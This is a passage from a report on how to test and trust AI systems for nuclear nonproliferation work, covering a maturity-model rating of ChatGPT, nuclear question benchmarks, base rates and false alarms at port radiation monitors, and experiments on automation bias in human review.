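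ChatGPT scores 2 for performance characterisation. Public tests had measured it on related tasks, including general science questions, but Steinmetz and colleagues had no results for nuclear science, and ChatGPT gave users no measure of uncertainty. It also scores 2 for bias and robustness. Researchers had explored both for other applications, and ChatGPT displayed warnings about some of its limits, such as the end date of its training data. The evidence for this score is fairly thin. It includes a ranking of seventh on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on competing answers, and that ranking does not obviously measure bias or robustness.

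Transparency scores 1. ChatGPT could explain an answer when asked, but the explanation came after the fact and might not match how the model had produced the answer. Users could not examine the weights, and this version had no web access, so it could not cite sources for particular claims. Steinmetz and colleagues thought this might be a major barrier for an analyst who has to attribute every conclusion.

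Safety and security scores 2, although OpenAI had advanced guardrails and used red teaming, both of which belong to level 3. The analyst's questions went to OpenAI, which the example treats as an untrusted third party, and the training data were private. Usability scores 3 for an intuitive interface, useful documentation, customisation and feedback collection.

This rating applies to one configuration of GPT-4-Turbo, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. A newer model might answer far more questions correctly, but it would need its own rating, and its scores would not automatically be higher, because most of the criteria concern what people have tested and what the supplier discloses.

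### Nuclear question sets

Steinmetz and colleagues wrote that testing ChatGPT on NuclearQA would have improved its maturity for the analyst's task. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) presented 100 questions that specialists wrote from scratch for language models. An older set, NQuAD, tested whether models could find answers in a supplied passage, so a model could do well without any knowledge of nuclear science. Three-quarters of the NuclearQA questions need only short answers, such as the number of neutrons in a uranium-238 atom, and the rest are open-ended. NNSA's nonproliferation research office supported the project.

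A specialist graded every response on a five-point scale from correct to nonsensical, since automatic scoring could go badly wrong. A program that compares letters, for instance, might give half marks to "H" as the symbol for helium. Llama 2, the best of four models, got 27 questions right and gave 32 nonsensical answers. Flan T5 got only 13 right but had a higher average grade, because many of its wrong answers were on topic. The team therefore ranked the models by correct answers alone. All four models were small even for 2023, so the results are weak evidence about present systems.

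*Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data* (Anwar, de Costa and colleagues, 2024) later compared ChatGPT alone with a version that first retrieved relevant documents. The most substantial successor is *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026). The team works at Los Alamos, and Michal Kucer also co-wrote the maturity model. The test has 1,239 questions: 750 true-or-false or yes-or-no, 206 numerical, and 283 that need a few words. Most of the material comes from one nuclear engineering textbook. A language model drafted many of the questions, and people then screened them.

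Yuchi and colleagues ran nine models three times each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did best overall, answering about 79 per cent of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and an Nvidia model were within a percentage point of it. GPT-4o, a close relative of the model in the analyst's example, got 72 per cent. Scores differed most on numerical questions, where gpt-oss-120B got 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 only 67 per cent, although GPT-5.2 was the strongest on the other two kinds of question.

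The overall figure slightly overstates what the models know. About three-fifths of the questions have only two possible answers, and a model that knew 60 per cent of those and guessed the rest would score about 80 per cent on them. The published error margins cover variation between the three runs, but not the variation that would come from choosing different questions. Another language model judged the short written answers, and Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts might depend on which model is the judge and how its instructions are worded.

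One of the test's sample questions shows how far the test is from an analyst's work. The question is how much natural uranium a plant needs to produce enriched fuel containing 1 kilogram of uranium-235, and the expected answer is 200 kilograms. The true answer depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. For fuel enriched to 3 per cent, leaving 0.2 per cent in the waste gives about 183 kilograms, and leaving 0.3 per cent gives about 219. Both count as correct because the test allows an error of 15 per cent. That tolerance is sensible for a textbook exercise, but an inspector trying to account for missing uranium would need the model to request the waste figure.

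### A current model on a classified network

Suppose the same analyst now has a current commercial model on a classified network, where all questions stay under government control. No laboratory has published a rating for this arrangement, so the scores below are hypothetical.

Performance characterisation could rise from 2 to 3 if the laboratory ran NuclearQAv2 on the exact model it had installed and repeated the runs to estimate uncertainty. An untested model on a classified computer would stay at 2, however capable it was. Results for the public version might not carry over if the installed version had different instructions or guardrails.

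Even if the model were moved, the score for bias and robustness would remain 2 until someone measured how the model's answers to the analyst's kind of question change with wording, language or missing context. Classified documents may also differ from anything in the public tests.

AI models might become more transparent. GPT-4-Turbo could not cite sources without web access, but a model can do so offline if engineers connect it to a document collection. The RADIANT-LLM system gives the source name and page number behind its output, including for files on a researcher's own computer, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026). Citations let an analyst check a claim, but they do not show how the model reached it.

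Access to the weights would allow closer study of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) describes an experiment on a language model adapted for questions about reactors. The researchers identified a group of neurons that seemed to have specialised in the subject. For most of these neurons, disabling one alone made no significant difference, but disabling the whole group made the model significantly worse. Nobody outside the supplier can run this experiment on a model whose weights are private, and installing such a model on a government computer does not by itself give laboratory staff the right to inspect its weights. A laboratory that chose gpt-oss-120B would avoid this obstacle because its weights are public. Either way, level 2 seems a realistic score if someone does the work, and level 3 would require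 a systematic study that users could understand.

Security would improve the most in practice, but its score would probably stay at 2. The analyst's questions would remain confidential, and government staff would provide some of the protection. But level 3 also requires users to know the sources of the training data, which commercial suppliers rarely disclose in full. Because a system must meet every criterion to reach a level, anyone who read only the score would miss the improvement.

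Usability could even fall in a classified installation. ChatGPT's usability score of 3 reflects its polished public interface, and a classified installation may have a plainer interface, less documentation and no easy way to send feedback to the supplier.

### Hard cases

A system that performs badly can still score well for performance characterisation. A diversion detector that misses 40 per cent of simulated diversions could reach level 4 if a laboratory had tested it exhaustively, while an excellent detector that nobody had tested would stay at level 1. Steinmetz and colleagues accept this. They write that the dimension captures how well people know the performance, and that the user decides what performance the task can tolerate. They want users to see the scores together with the performance figures.

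This is a good answer as long as the figures are reported with the score. An analyst who knows that the detector misses 40 per cent of diversions can treat the absence of an alarm as weak evidence that no diversion occurred. But a manager who sees only the scores could easily mistake a 4 for a mark of quality, particularly because some of the other scores do reflect quality. For example, level 3 for safety and security requires defences that prevent misuse, and level 3 for usability requires an interface that works.

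*Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems*, Steinmetz's poster for NNSA's nonproliferation research programme, appears to present an earlier version. It gives bias and robustness separate rows and reserves the top level for bias for systems with "minimized error". The current version calls for an estimate of the error but does not require that it be reduced. Separate rows would also have made clear that PhaseNet's developers had done some work on bias, which the combined score of 1 does not show.

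A developer could also raise a score by choosing a convenient target task. If the task is "nuclear science question answering", a textbook test may be enough for level 3. If it is "helping an analyst interpret an ambiguous site visit report", the same test counts only as evidence from a similar task. Level 4 of the maturity model gives some protection against this because it requires measuring how well people do the user task with the system's help. Below that level, protection depends largely on whether the user helped define the task.

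Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective, which they attribute to criteria broad enough to fit many kinds of AI. They say they have found the model "tremendously useful" for structuring conversations between developers and users, but they do not report a trial in which separate experts scored the same system. Their own examples leave room for disagreement. They give ChatGPT a 3 for usability, a level that calls for established usability testing, although their reasons do not mention any such tests. Subjectivity matters less in a conversation, where the other side can ask for reasons. But they also propose using the levels to specify requirements for a system, and a developer scoring its own product against those requirements would have an incentive to be generous. An independent second score, with written reasons, would reduce that risk.

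The maturity model sets no minimum score for deployment. Steinmetz and colleagues regard level 4 as an aspiration for most systems and say that level 1, 2 or 3 will often be the right target, because tasks differ in what they require. They also let users treat a criterion as vital or irrelevant. This flexibility is hard to avoid, since any universal pass mark would be too strict for writing training scenarios or too lax for accusing a state of diversion. ChatGPT's scores add up to 10 and PhaseNet's to 8, but neither the analyst nor the seismologist can decide from these totals whether to use the system. Someone still has to set a threshold for each task, based on the consequences of errors. Steinmetz and colleagues do not say what transparency score would be high enough, even for the analyst in their own example.

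## Testing a system when real cases are rare or hidden

A system reaches the maturity model's third level for performance only after systematic tests on the target task. Seismologists can run such tests on an Italian phase picker because they have plenty of recorded earthquakes. People testing a system that looks for smuggled plutonium or secret enrichment have very few real cases, and smugglers and governments are hiding others. Because real cases are rare, most alarms are false even when a system is accurate, and testers have little direct evidence of how often it misses a threat.

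### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 shipping containers a year, and 10 of them carry a real threat. Its system catches 95 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless containers. On average it catches 9.5 of the 10 threats but flags about 1,000 harmless containers. Staff face about 1,009 alarms a year, of which fewer than 1 per cent are real.

By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall to 9.5 a year, or about 1 in 10,500 harmless containers. Better detection barely helps, because if the system caught all 10 threats but still flagged 1 per cent of harmless containers, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent.

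The result depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows for most of these tasks. The same system gives very different results as the number of real threats changes:

| Real threats per 100,000 containers | Threats caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |

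An alarm that is probably false can still be useful. With 10 threats a year, an alarm raises the chance that a container holds one from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. A second check with the same error rates, used only on the flagged containers, would leave about 9 real alarms and 10 false ones, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another detector that only counts gamma rays would probably flag the same ceramic tiles, while an instrument that identifies the isotope might clear them.

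US ports use a sequence of this kind. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had 1,250 radiation portal monitors in October 2020, and its rules require officers to resolve every confirmed alarm by identifying its cause, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2022). *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that more than 20 million cargo containers and 100 million vehicles were passing through the ports each year, and that harmless radioactive goods caused hundreds of thousands of alarms.

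Real threats at ports are probably far rarer than in the example. Authorities worldwide report only a handful of seizures of nuclear and radiological material a year, according to *Radionuclide identification algorithm for organic scintillator-based radiation portal monitor* (Paff, Di Fulvio and colleagues). Seizure counts leave out smugglers who got through, so they do not give the true base rate. *Detection of radioactive material entering national ports* (2010), which proposes a statistical method for portal data, assumes a chance of one in a billion for each man-made source. If that were right for a given source, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in a billion for half the alarms for that source to be real.

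The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) records two speakers with different priorities. Angela Sheffield of NNSA said that decisions on diplomacy, military operations or economic measures leave "little tolerance for false positives". Emma Hague, a data scientist in the Energy Department's intelligence office, said analysts will typically want a model that misses as little as possible. These preferences are compatible if analysts review what a sensitive model selects and discard most of it, but they conflict if the model's list goes straight to a minister.

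### How many cases a claim needs

Testers can measure false alarms much more easily than misses, because harmless cases are plentiful. *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats* (2019) used radiographs of commercial cargo to count how many containers held a dense object at least as large as various test objects. It found that a false alarm rate below 1 per cent was plausible for the larger test objects, but innocent objects the size of the smaller ones were far too common. The software also made an unexpected error in roughly 0.7 per cent of containers, where it failed to remove part of the container's own frame and treated it as the largest dense object.

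Measuring misses requires real threats, or at least real nuclear material. If a system has a miss rate of *m* and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5 per cent, since a higher miss rate would produce a perfect record less than one time in 20. Solving for *m* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

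Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 real cases without a miss, or about 470 if the system misses one. A perfect record on 20 cases leaves an upper bound of nearly 14 per cent, so the system could still be missing one threat in eight. Showing a false alarm rate below 1 in 10,500 likewise takes about 31,500 harmless containers with no alarm, a number that a busy port could supply.

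An upper bound on the miss rate from one set of test conditions may not hold under others, as Paff and colleagues' own experiment shows. They sent radioactive sources, including 6.6 grams of weapons-grade plutonium and 51 grams of highly enriched uranium, past a pedestrian portal on an electric cart, 30 times each. At 1.2 metres a second, the portal generally detected every source in every run. For a source detected in all 30 runs, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 9.5 per cent. But at 2.2 metres a second, the portal detected americium-241 and cobalt-57, the sources with the lowest-energy gamma rays, in only about half the runs.

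Independent trials are also harder to obtain than they seem. Repeated passes of one source on one cart mostly measure random variation in the radiation count. They provide little evidence about whether the system would detect material when a smuggler changes the shielding, packing or quantity. Thirty sources from 30 separate seizures would be much stronger evidence than 30 passes of one source, even though the formula gives the same bound for both.

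Nobody can collect 300 cases of secret weapons programmes. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and there are few confirmed attempts by others. Any claim that a system misses fewer than 1 per cent of such programmes therefore needs evidence other than a count of successes. Testers can measure how well the system does parts of the task, such as recognising cooling equipment, on thousands of ordinary industrial sites. They would still need separate evidence that it can tell whether cooling equipment belongs to an enrichment plant. The aluminium tubes case suggests that the worst errors can occur in this kind of inference.

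### What simulated cases can add

Developers usually respond to this shortage with simulation. A physicist can calculate the gamma rays that would emerge from plutonium behind 2 centimetres of lead, then generate as many noisy spectra as a test requires. This is a good way to find faults. If a detector misses shielded plutonium in a realistic simulation, developers have reason to repair it before a real case occurs. They can also vary the shielding or the speed of the vehicle to find the point where detection fails.

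Simulated cases are much weaker evidence that a system will work in use. The 2010 method for portal data never confused a man-made source with naturally radioactive cargo in 10,000 simulations. Treating these as independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the rate of that error. But the bound applies only to simulated containers, whose signal weakened linearly with distance from the detector. *Detection of radioactive material entering national ports* notes that the classifier does not depend on this formula, though the test data do.

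Running more simulations estimates the simulated miss rate more precisely but does not show how far it is from the real one. A few real measurements may therefore be most valuable as a check on the simulation. If the simulation accurately predicts the spectra of 20 sources that a laboratory owns, there is more reason to trust its predictions for the same materials behind new shielding.

Testers can also combine real and simulated data. Paff and colleagues measured vials of medical isotopes for 30 minutes each, then drew small samples of the recorded pulses to imitate patients walking through a portal. The samples contained real detector noise, but they came from stationary vials close to a single detector, so they did not show how the portal would respond to different patients in motion.

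Simulation works best where physics determines the signal, as it does for a gamma-ray spectrum. It is less useful for predicting what a government will do. Sheffield told the 2021 workshop that simulations and staged experiments cannot include every route to a weapon, and that their data will always differ from the data a system receives in use. Testing software can also have faults. CBP officials told GAO that testing new portal monitors against threats they considered improbable required special, complex software. Errors in that software added to the programme's delays.

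### How an ordinary test can mislead

In May 2023, researchers from Sandia, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest national laboratories took part in a conference session on testing AI for nonproliferation. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) explains why the standard method, a final test on a random share of the data withheld from development, works badly in this field. The paper describes the problems but does not measure how much each one inflates a score, so the worked examples below are hypothetical.

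The test data may not represent the cases that matter. A random sample will have the same gaps as the collection it comes from. If an archive of satellite images contains 60 known nuclear sites, most of them large and old, then a test set of 12 will also be mostly large and old. A detector could pass that test and still miss a small new plant inside a warehouse. Los Alamos researchers addressed part of this problem with a framework for comparing image models on satellite scenes from different regions. An average score across regions could hide poor results in one of them.

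Test data can also leak into development. The obvious form is a test image that also appears in the training set, or one that shows the same plant as a training image a week later. Anderson and colleagues warn about a less visible form, in which developers repeatedly check new versions against the same test set and choose the one that scores best. Suppose they build 20 versions, each of which truly detects 80 per cent of threats, and try them all on 20 real cases. If the versions make unrelated errors, there is about a 76 per cent chance that at least one catches 19 or all 20. The developers would then report a detection rate of 95 per cent or more for a system that still detects only 80 per cent of threats.

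Developers are especially tempted to allow leakage when real cases are scarce, because they need the same cases for training, choosing a version and testing. Cross-validation eases the shortage by rotating which cases are withheld, but it doesn't prevent leakage if developers repeat the process until the score looks good. It is safer for someone outside the team to hold a final test set and use it once. With only 40 real cases, though, withholding 20 halves the number available for training, and even if the system detects all 20, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 14 per cent.

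Leakage is also hard to rule out for commercial language models. For example, a supplier may have trained its model on the textbook that most of the NuclearQAv2 questions come from.

Even a clean test on representative cases can use the wrong measure. If a developer tested the container system, with its 95 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false alarm rate, on 500 threats and 500 harmless containers, it would raise 475 real alarms and 5 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct. At a port where 1 container in 10,000 is a threat, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Both figures are accurate, but only the second describes the officers' work. A developer can avoid this confusion by reporting the detection and false alarm rates separately, then calculating the number of alarms for a range of plausible base rates.

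A laboratory that installs a smaller version of a model to save computing power needs test results for that version. Quantising shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely, and pruning shrinks it by removing some of them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Scalable workflow for evaluating and optimizing large language models* (2025) describes a process for checking the truthfulness of Meta's Llama 3.1 models in full, quantised and pruned forms.

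The data can also drift after deployment. Hospitals adopt new isotopes, importers bring in different goods and detectors age, so the data gradually become less like those the system was tested on. Anderson and colleagues suggest monitoring the distribution of a system's predicted probabilities and repeatedly checking its calibration. A sudden rise in high scores, for example, might mean that a new kind of tile has reached the market.

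Such monitoring detects false alarms much better than misses. Officers investigate alarms and soon learn which were false, but nobody opens most of the containers that the system clears. A growing number of misses could go unnoticed for years while the false alarm rate looked excellent. Agencies could counter this by searching a random sample of cleared containers and secretly sending test sources through the lanes. Random searches would rarely find a real threat at these base rates, so the test sources would provide most of the evidence.

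### When a state is hiding its programme

Distribution shift is more difficult to handle when a state conceals a weapons programme, because the state deliberately changes the data that would reveal it. Ordinary drift may happen to affect unimportant features, but a government that knows what signs analysts look for will hide them, as India did at Pokhran after 1995.

Concealment also distorts the historical record used for testing. Suppose 20 states have run secret programmes and investigators have found 12. A detector that recognises all 12 would score perfectly on the test, but its true detection rate across all 20 could be from 60 to 100 per cent. The missing programmes are probably the best hidden, so there is no reason to expect the detector to do equally well on them.

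Some of those programmes may even be among the supposedly harmless examples. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) recalls that international safeguards largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. Developers compiling a test set in 1990 might have labelled some of Iraq's undeclared sites as innocent. The test would then have counted correct detections of those sites as false alarms.

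Allison and Herzog describe a contest between technologies that help states conceal weapons programmes and technologies that help others detect them. Their index is a concealment score minus a detection score. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, to reflect a consensus that detection is currently ahead. In their simulations, AI helps concealment improve smoothly, while detection improves in jumps after crises. The scores are illustrative, and they present the index as a way to structure analysis, not to predict events. It cannot be used to estimate the error rate of any detector. Other researchers doubt that states will find it easy to use new technology in their nuclear programmes.

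Their account of how states respond is more useful for testing. A state may openly develop civilian technology while postponing a decision on weapons, hide a weapons programme, or race to build a bomb before anyone can stop it. A sudden improvement in detection could lead a hiding state to pause, retreat or race. A successful detector may therefore change both the base rate of weapons programmes and the signs they leave, so good results from before deployment would be less reliable afterwards.

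Testers could tell a separate team exactly how the detector works and ask it to disguise a simulated programme. If the team succeeds, it has found a weakness, but a failure would be only modestly reassuring, since a government would have years to prepare and could try methods the team never considered.

Evidence that a detector works should stay valid longer if the detector relies on signs that are hard to hide. Allison and Herzog note that uranium enrichment and plutonium separation produce emissions or need large facilities, while the final assembly of a weapon can take place in small laboratories. A system that looks for the heat or power supply of an enrichment plant is harder to defeat than one that has learned the roof colour of known plants, although both might get the same score on an ordinary test.

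### Calibration and coverage

A reliable measure of confidence would help analysts decide which outputs to check first. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trained a language model called NukeLM on abstracts of scientific papers held by the Energy Department, then taught it to sort abstracts into 60 disciplines. Analysts could use such a model to follow what other countries are researching. The laboratory's researchers compared three ways of estimating how uncertain the model's answers were. Their result, which Anderson and colleagues report from the 2023 session, shows that methods with similar calibration can still differ considerably.

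Belief matching trains the model to produce a range of plausible probabilities for each discipline. The hierarchical correlated version also accounts for which disciplines are related. Dropout runs the same abstract through the model repeatedly with different neurons switched off at random, and measures uncertainty by how much the results differ.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Expected calibration error | Computing time for sampling |
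|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 68.3% | 70.4% | 0.129 | 2.47 minutes |
| Hierarchical correlated belief matching | 67.3% | 79.5% | 0.132 | 1.47 minutes |
| Dropout | 68.7% | 83.3% | 0.131 | 216.75 minutes |

Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Testers group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and average the gaps. An error of 0.13 means stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. The researchers tuned all three methods to a similar calibration error so they could compare them on other measures.

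Coverage is the share of cases in which a method's set of possible answers contains the right one. For example, a method might report that an abstract belongs to nuclear chemistry, reactor physics or materials science, instead of giving a single best guess. The methods had similar accuracy and calibration error, but belief matching left the correct discipline out of the set for about 30% of abstracts, compared with 17% for dropout.

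Dropout had the best coverage but took about 147 times as long as the hierarchical method, whose coverage was within four percentage points. An agency sorting millions of abstracts might reasonably choose the faster method, while an analyst examining 50 documents for a serious accusation could wait for the slower one. Coverage alone should not decide the choice, because a set listing all 60 disciplines would always contain the right one but would be useless. The published figures omit the average set size and each method's target coverage, so they do not show that 83.3 per cent is good.

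The comparison used an older and fairly small model on a task with many examples of each common answer. Calibration is harder to judge when threats are rare. In the container example, a system that gave every container a zero chance of being a threat would miss every threat, yet its expected calibration error would be only 0.0001. An agency needs to know whether the few high scores are right, and checking that requires a reasonable number of high-scoring cases whose true status is known.

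### Alarm rates at US ports

Radiation portals provide some of the best public evidence from AI in daily use. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed machine-learning software called ERNIE (Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation). It analyses data from existing portals. By 2022, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had added it to at least 60 monitors at US seaports. CBP officials told the Government Accountability Office that nuisance alarms, which are caused by harmless radioactive goods, had fallen by a factor of ten at one of these ports.

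In the container example, a tenfold reduction would cut false alarms from about 1,000 to 100 and raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.9 to 8.7 per cent. But the tenfold figure is the officials' account of a single port, and GAO gives no counts from before and after. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab technologies continue to protect the nation against explosives, radiological and nuclear* claims a dramatic reduction in the burden on border agents but gives no figures.

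GAO does not report a detection rate for ERNIE either. The software is meant to be more sensitive to threats as well as to reduce nuisance alarms, but the tenfold drop in nuisance alarms is evidence only of the second. An operator could achieve the same drop by making a portal less sensitive. There is no evidence that this happened with ERNIE, but ruling it out would require the detection rates before and after the change.

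CBP had already tried to reduce these alarms by changing the settings on its existing monitors. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2016) found that 70 per cent of the locations that adopted the new settings reported that lighter congestion had improved safety. That suggests fewer alarms, though it is not a measured alarm rate. A fair assessment of ERNIE would therefore compare it with monitors using the new settings. CBP also planned to extend ERNIE to land borders, where the mix of cargo and vehicles is different and its success at one seaport may not carry over.

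A related purchase of new monitors shows the risk of relying on forecasts. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) reported that the Department of Homeland Security expected enhanced monitors to produce up to 99 per cent fewer nuisance alarms. By 2022, CBP officials were telling GAO that the new monitors had higher nuisance alarm rates in tests than the old ones. They estimated that each new monitor would require an extra 30 to 40 minutes of secondary scanning a day.

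The new monitors nevertheless passed a test against their requirements in October 2021. CBP and the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office had agreed in 2020 to allow a nuisance alarm rate nearly double the existing fleet's, according to CBP officials. Those officials thought the obligation to detect improbable threats had contributed to the high alarm rate. The weapons office denied that it had caused the delays. Officials from both hoped machine learning might reduce the alarms later, but said the monitors would have to be in use before the software could learn from them. The weapons office has since abandoned a second phase of the purchase and is still trying to reduce nuisance alarms in the monitors it is buying, GAO reports.

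In *Faster detection of radioactive materials at border crossings*, the French research institute CEA-List claims a much lower false alarm rate for its vehicle detectors, less than 1 in 10,000. That would be almost low enough for half the alarms in the container example to be real. But it is unclear whether the figure counts alarms from harmless radioactive cargo, which cause most of the work at US ports, or only alarms with no radioactive source.

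Congress set a more demanding test for an earlier generation of portals. The department had to certify a significant increase in operational effectiveness before buying them in full, and it expected them to reduce both missed threats and innocent alarms, according to GAO (2009). CBP could gather comparable evidence for ERNIE by sending the same test sources and ordinary cargo through a lane, then analysing the recorded signals with and without the software. The detection rates might have to stay secret, but an independent body with clearance could at least confirm that they had not fallen.

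## Explanations and human review

Developers who cannot measure how often a system misses real threats often promise instead that a person will make the final decision. Many specialists consider this a requirement. Emma Hague, of the Energy Department's intelligence office, told NNSA's 2021 workshop that intelligence is by definition what people think, so its production must always centre on people (Borders et al.). Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, wants safeguards to ensure that AI in nuclear early warning supports human judgment rather than replacing it.

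Human review provides assurance only if the reviewer would notice a wrong output and could stop it. The reviewer needs time, evidence from outside the system, enough skill to recognise an error, and the authority to reject the output. In experiments, people often overlook a system's errors even on simple tasks. Explanations of how a system reached its output might help, but some are wrong and others are easy to misread.

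### What a reviewer needs

If software labels 10,000 satellite images as harmless and one analyst has eight hours to check them, the analyst has less than 3 seconds for each image. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) found that people took about 5 seconds on average to search a picture containing only ten letters. The analyst could therefore open every image without reviewing them properly.

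With independent evidence, a reviewer can check whether a finding is true as well as whether it sounds reasonable. If a classifier reports plutonium-239 and points to gamma-ray peaks at 375 and 414 kiloelectronvolts, a physicist can open the spectrum and look for them. The peaks are then the evidence for the finding, and how the classifier works matters much less. A language model's summary of 1,000 pages is harder to check. The reviewer can check the passages it cites, but has to go back to the full documents to find what it left out.

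The skill a reviewer needs depends on the case. An inspector who knows enrichment plants well may still be unable to tell whether software has mislabelled an unfamiliar piece of reprocessing equipment.

Authority matters because a reviewer who is right may still be unable to change the outcome. In 2002, the US Energy Department could record its disagreement with other agencies' finding about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but it could not make them withdraw it. A duty officer who can pass on an alarm alone but needs a superior's signature to dismiss it is in a similar position.

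Human review of alarms can reduce false alarms but not missed threats, because even a well-equipped reviewer sees only the cases referred to them. At a port, a missed threat is in a container that the system cleared, so it never reaches the reviewer.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It already matters for safeguards because AI helps inspectors review surveillance footage, according to the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*.

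In some of the most relevant experiments, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia asked online workers to look for a T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. Each person judged 120 images, 60 per cent of which contained a T. In most of these experiments, blue boxes marked the letters that a machine-learning model had supposedly picked out, and the instructions warned that the model could be wrong. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, which let them set the error rate exactly.

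Without boxes, 37 people found about 74 per cent of the Ts. In the next experiment, 208 people worked with boxes that were right in 50 to 95 per cent of images, depending on the group. More accurate boxes improved people's overall results. But when the supposed model missed a T, participants were less likely to find it than people who worked without boxes.

False alarms were easier to catch, since participants only had to look at the letter inside the box. But people caught significantly fewer of them when the boxes were 95 per cent accurate than when they were 50 per cent accurate. The evidence for this decline is a little weak, because each person in the 95 per cent group saw only two images that had a box but no T, and a follow-up over a narrower range of accuracy found a decline that was not statistically significant. The evidence that people do worse on misses than on false alarms is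 stronger, and the follow-up again found a significant difference.

People who misjudged the model also did worse. In the 50 per cent group, those who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67 per cent of the images it got wrong, compared with 85 per cent for those who estimated correctly. This does not prove that too much trust caused the errors, because careless participants might do badly at both estimating accuracy and judging images. Instructions about which images mattered most made little difference to how many false alarms people caught, but stressing the images without a T helped them find Ts that the model had missed.

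In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues tested a task closer to safeguards work. Participants looked for tall, curved (hyperboloid) cooling towers in photographs that also included smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. The simulated aid was right 80 per cent of the time. Correct outputs helped both novices recruited online and nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia. The novices did worse with a wrong output than with no aid, but the experts did not.

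The experts' result is encouraging, but the paper says only that there were "a small number" of them, and cooling towers are familiar to fuel cycle specialists. Gastelum and colleagues warn that inspectors may make decisions more like novices when they meet unfamiliar technology.

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting such tools to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, because people correct false alarms more easily and an inspector can ask a colleague about a doubtful one. This is sensible when targets are fairly common, as they were in the letter task. But in the earlier container-screening example, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms are real, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Gastelum and colleagues acknowledge that too many false alarms can make users disengage, and that results will depend on how common targets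 are.

Studies in other fields also suggest that expertise helps people resist automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used specialists doing realistic work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. These counts are approximate, because the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten.

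The closest evidence on national security professionals comes from *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), an experiment that compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group was less susceptible to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It also studied algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, and found that reducing either problem does not automatically reduce the other. Training that made analysts more sceptical could therefore lead them to ignore sound warnings.

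These results may not extend far beyond the academy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", although he thought it showed what training could achieve. Cadets are also not intelligence analysts, and no one in this experiment or Sandia's had to judge whether a state was hiding a weapons programme.

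Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. They conclude that automation bias can cause otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors, and that organisations can reduce this bias through training, design and procedures.

The design of a tool affects how often people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. An analyst who can accept a finding with one click but has to write a page to reject it will probably accept more wrong findings.

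In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that setting was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Fact-checkers can compare confident predictions with the truth, but in a search for secret weapons programmes, the best-hidden ones may be among the sites that a system confidently clears, so the same policy could remove human review where it was most needed.

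### Why NNSA wanted explainable AI

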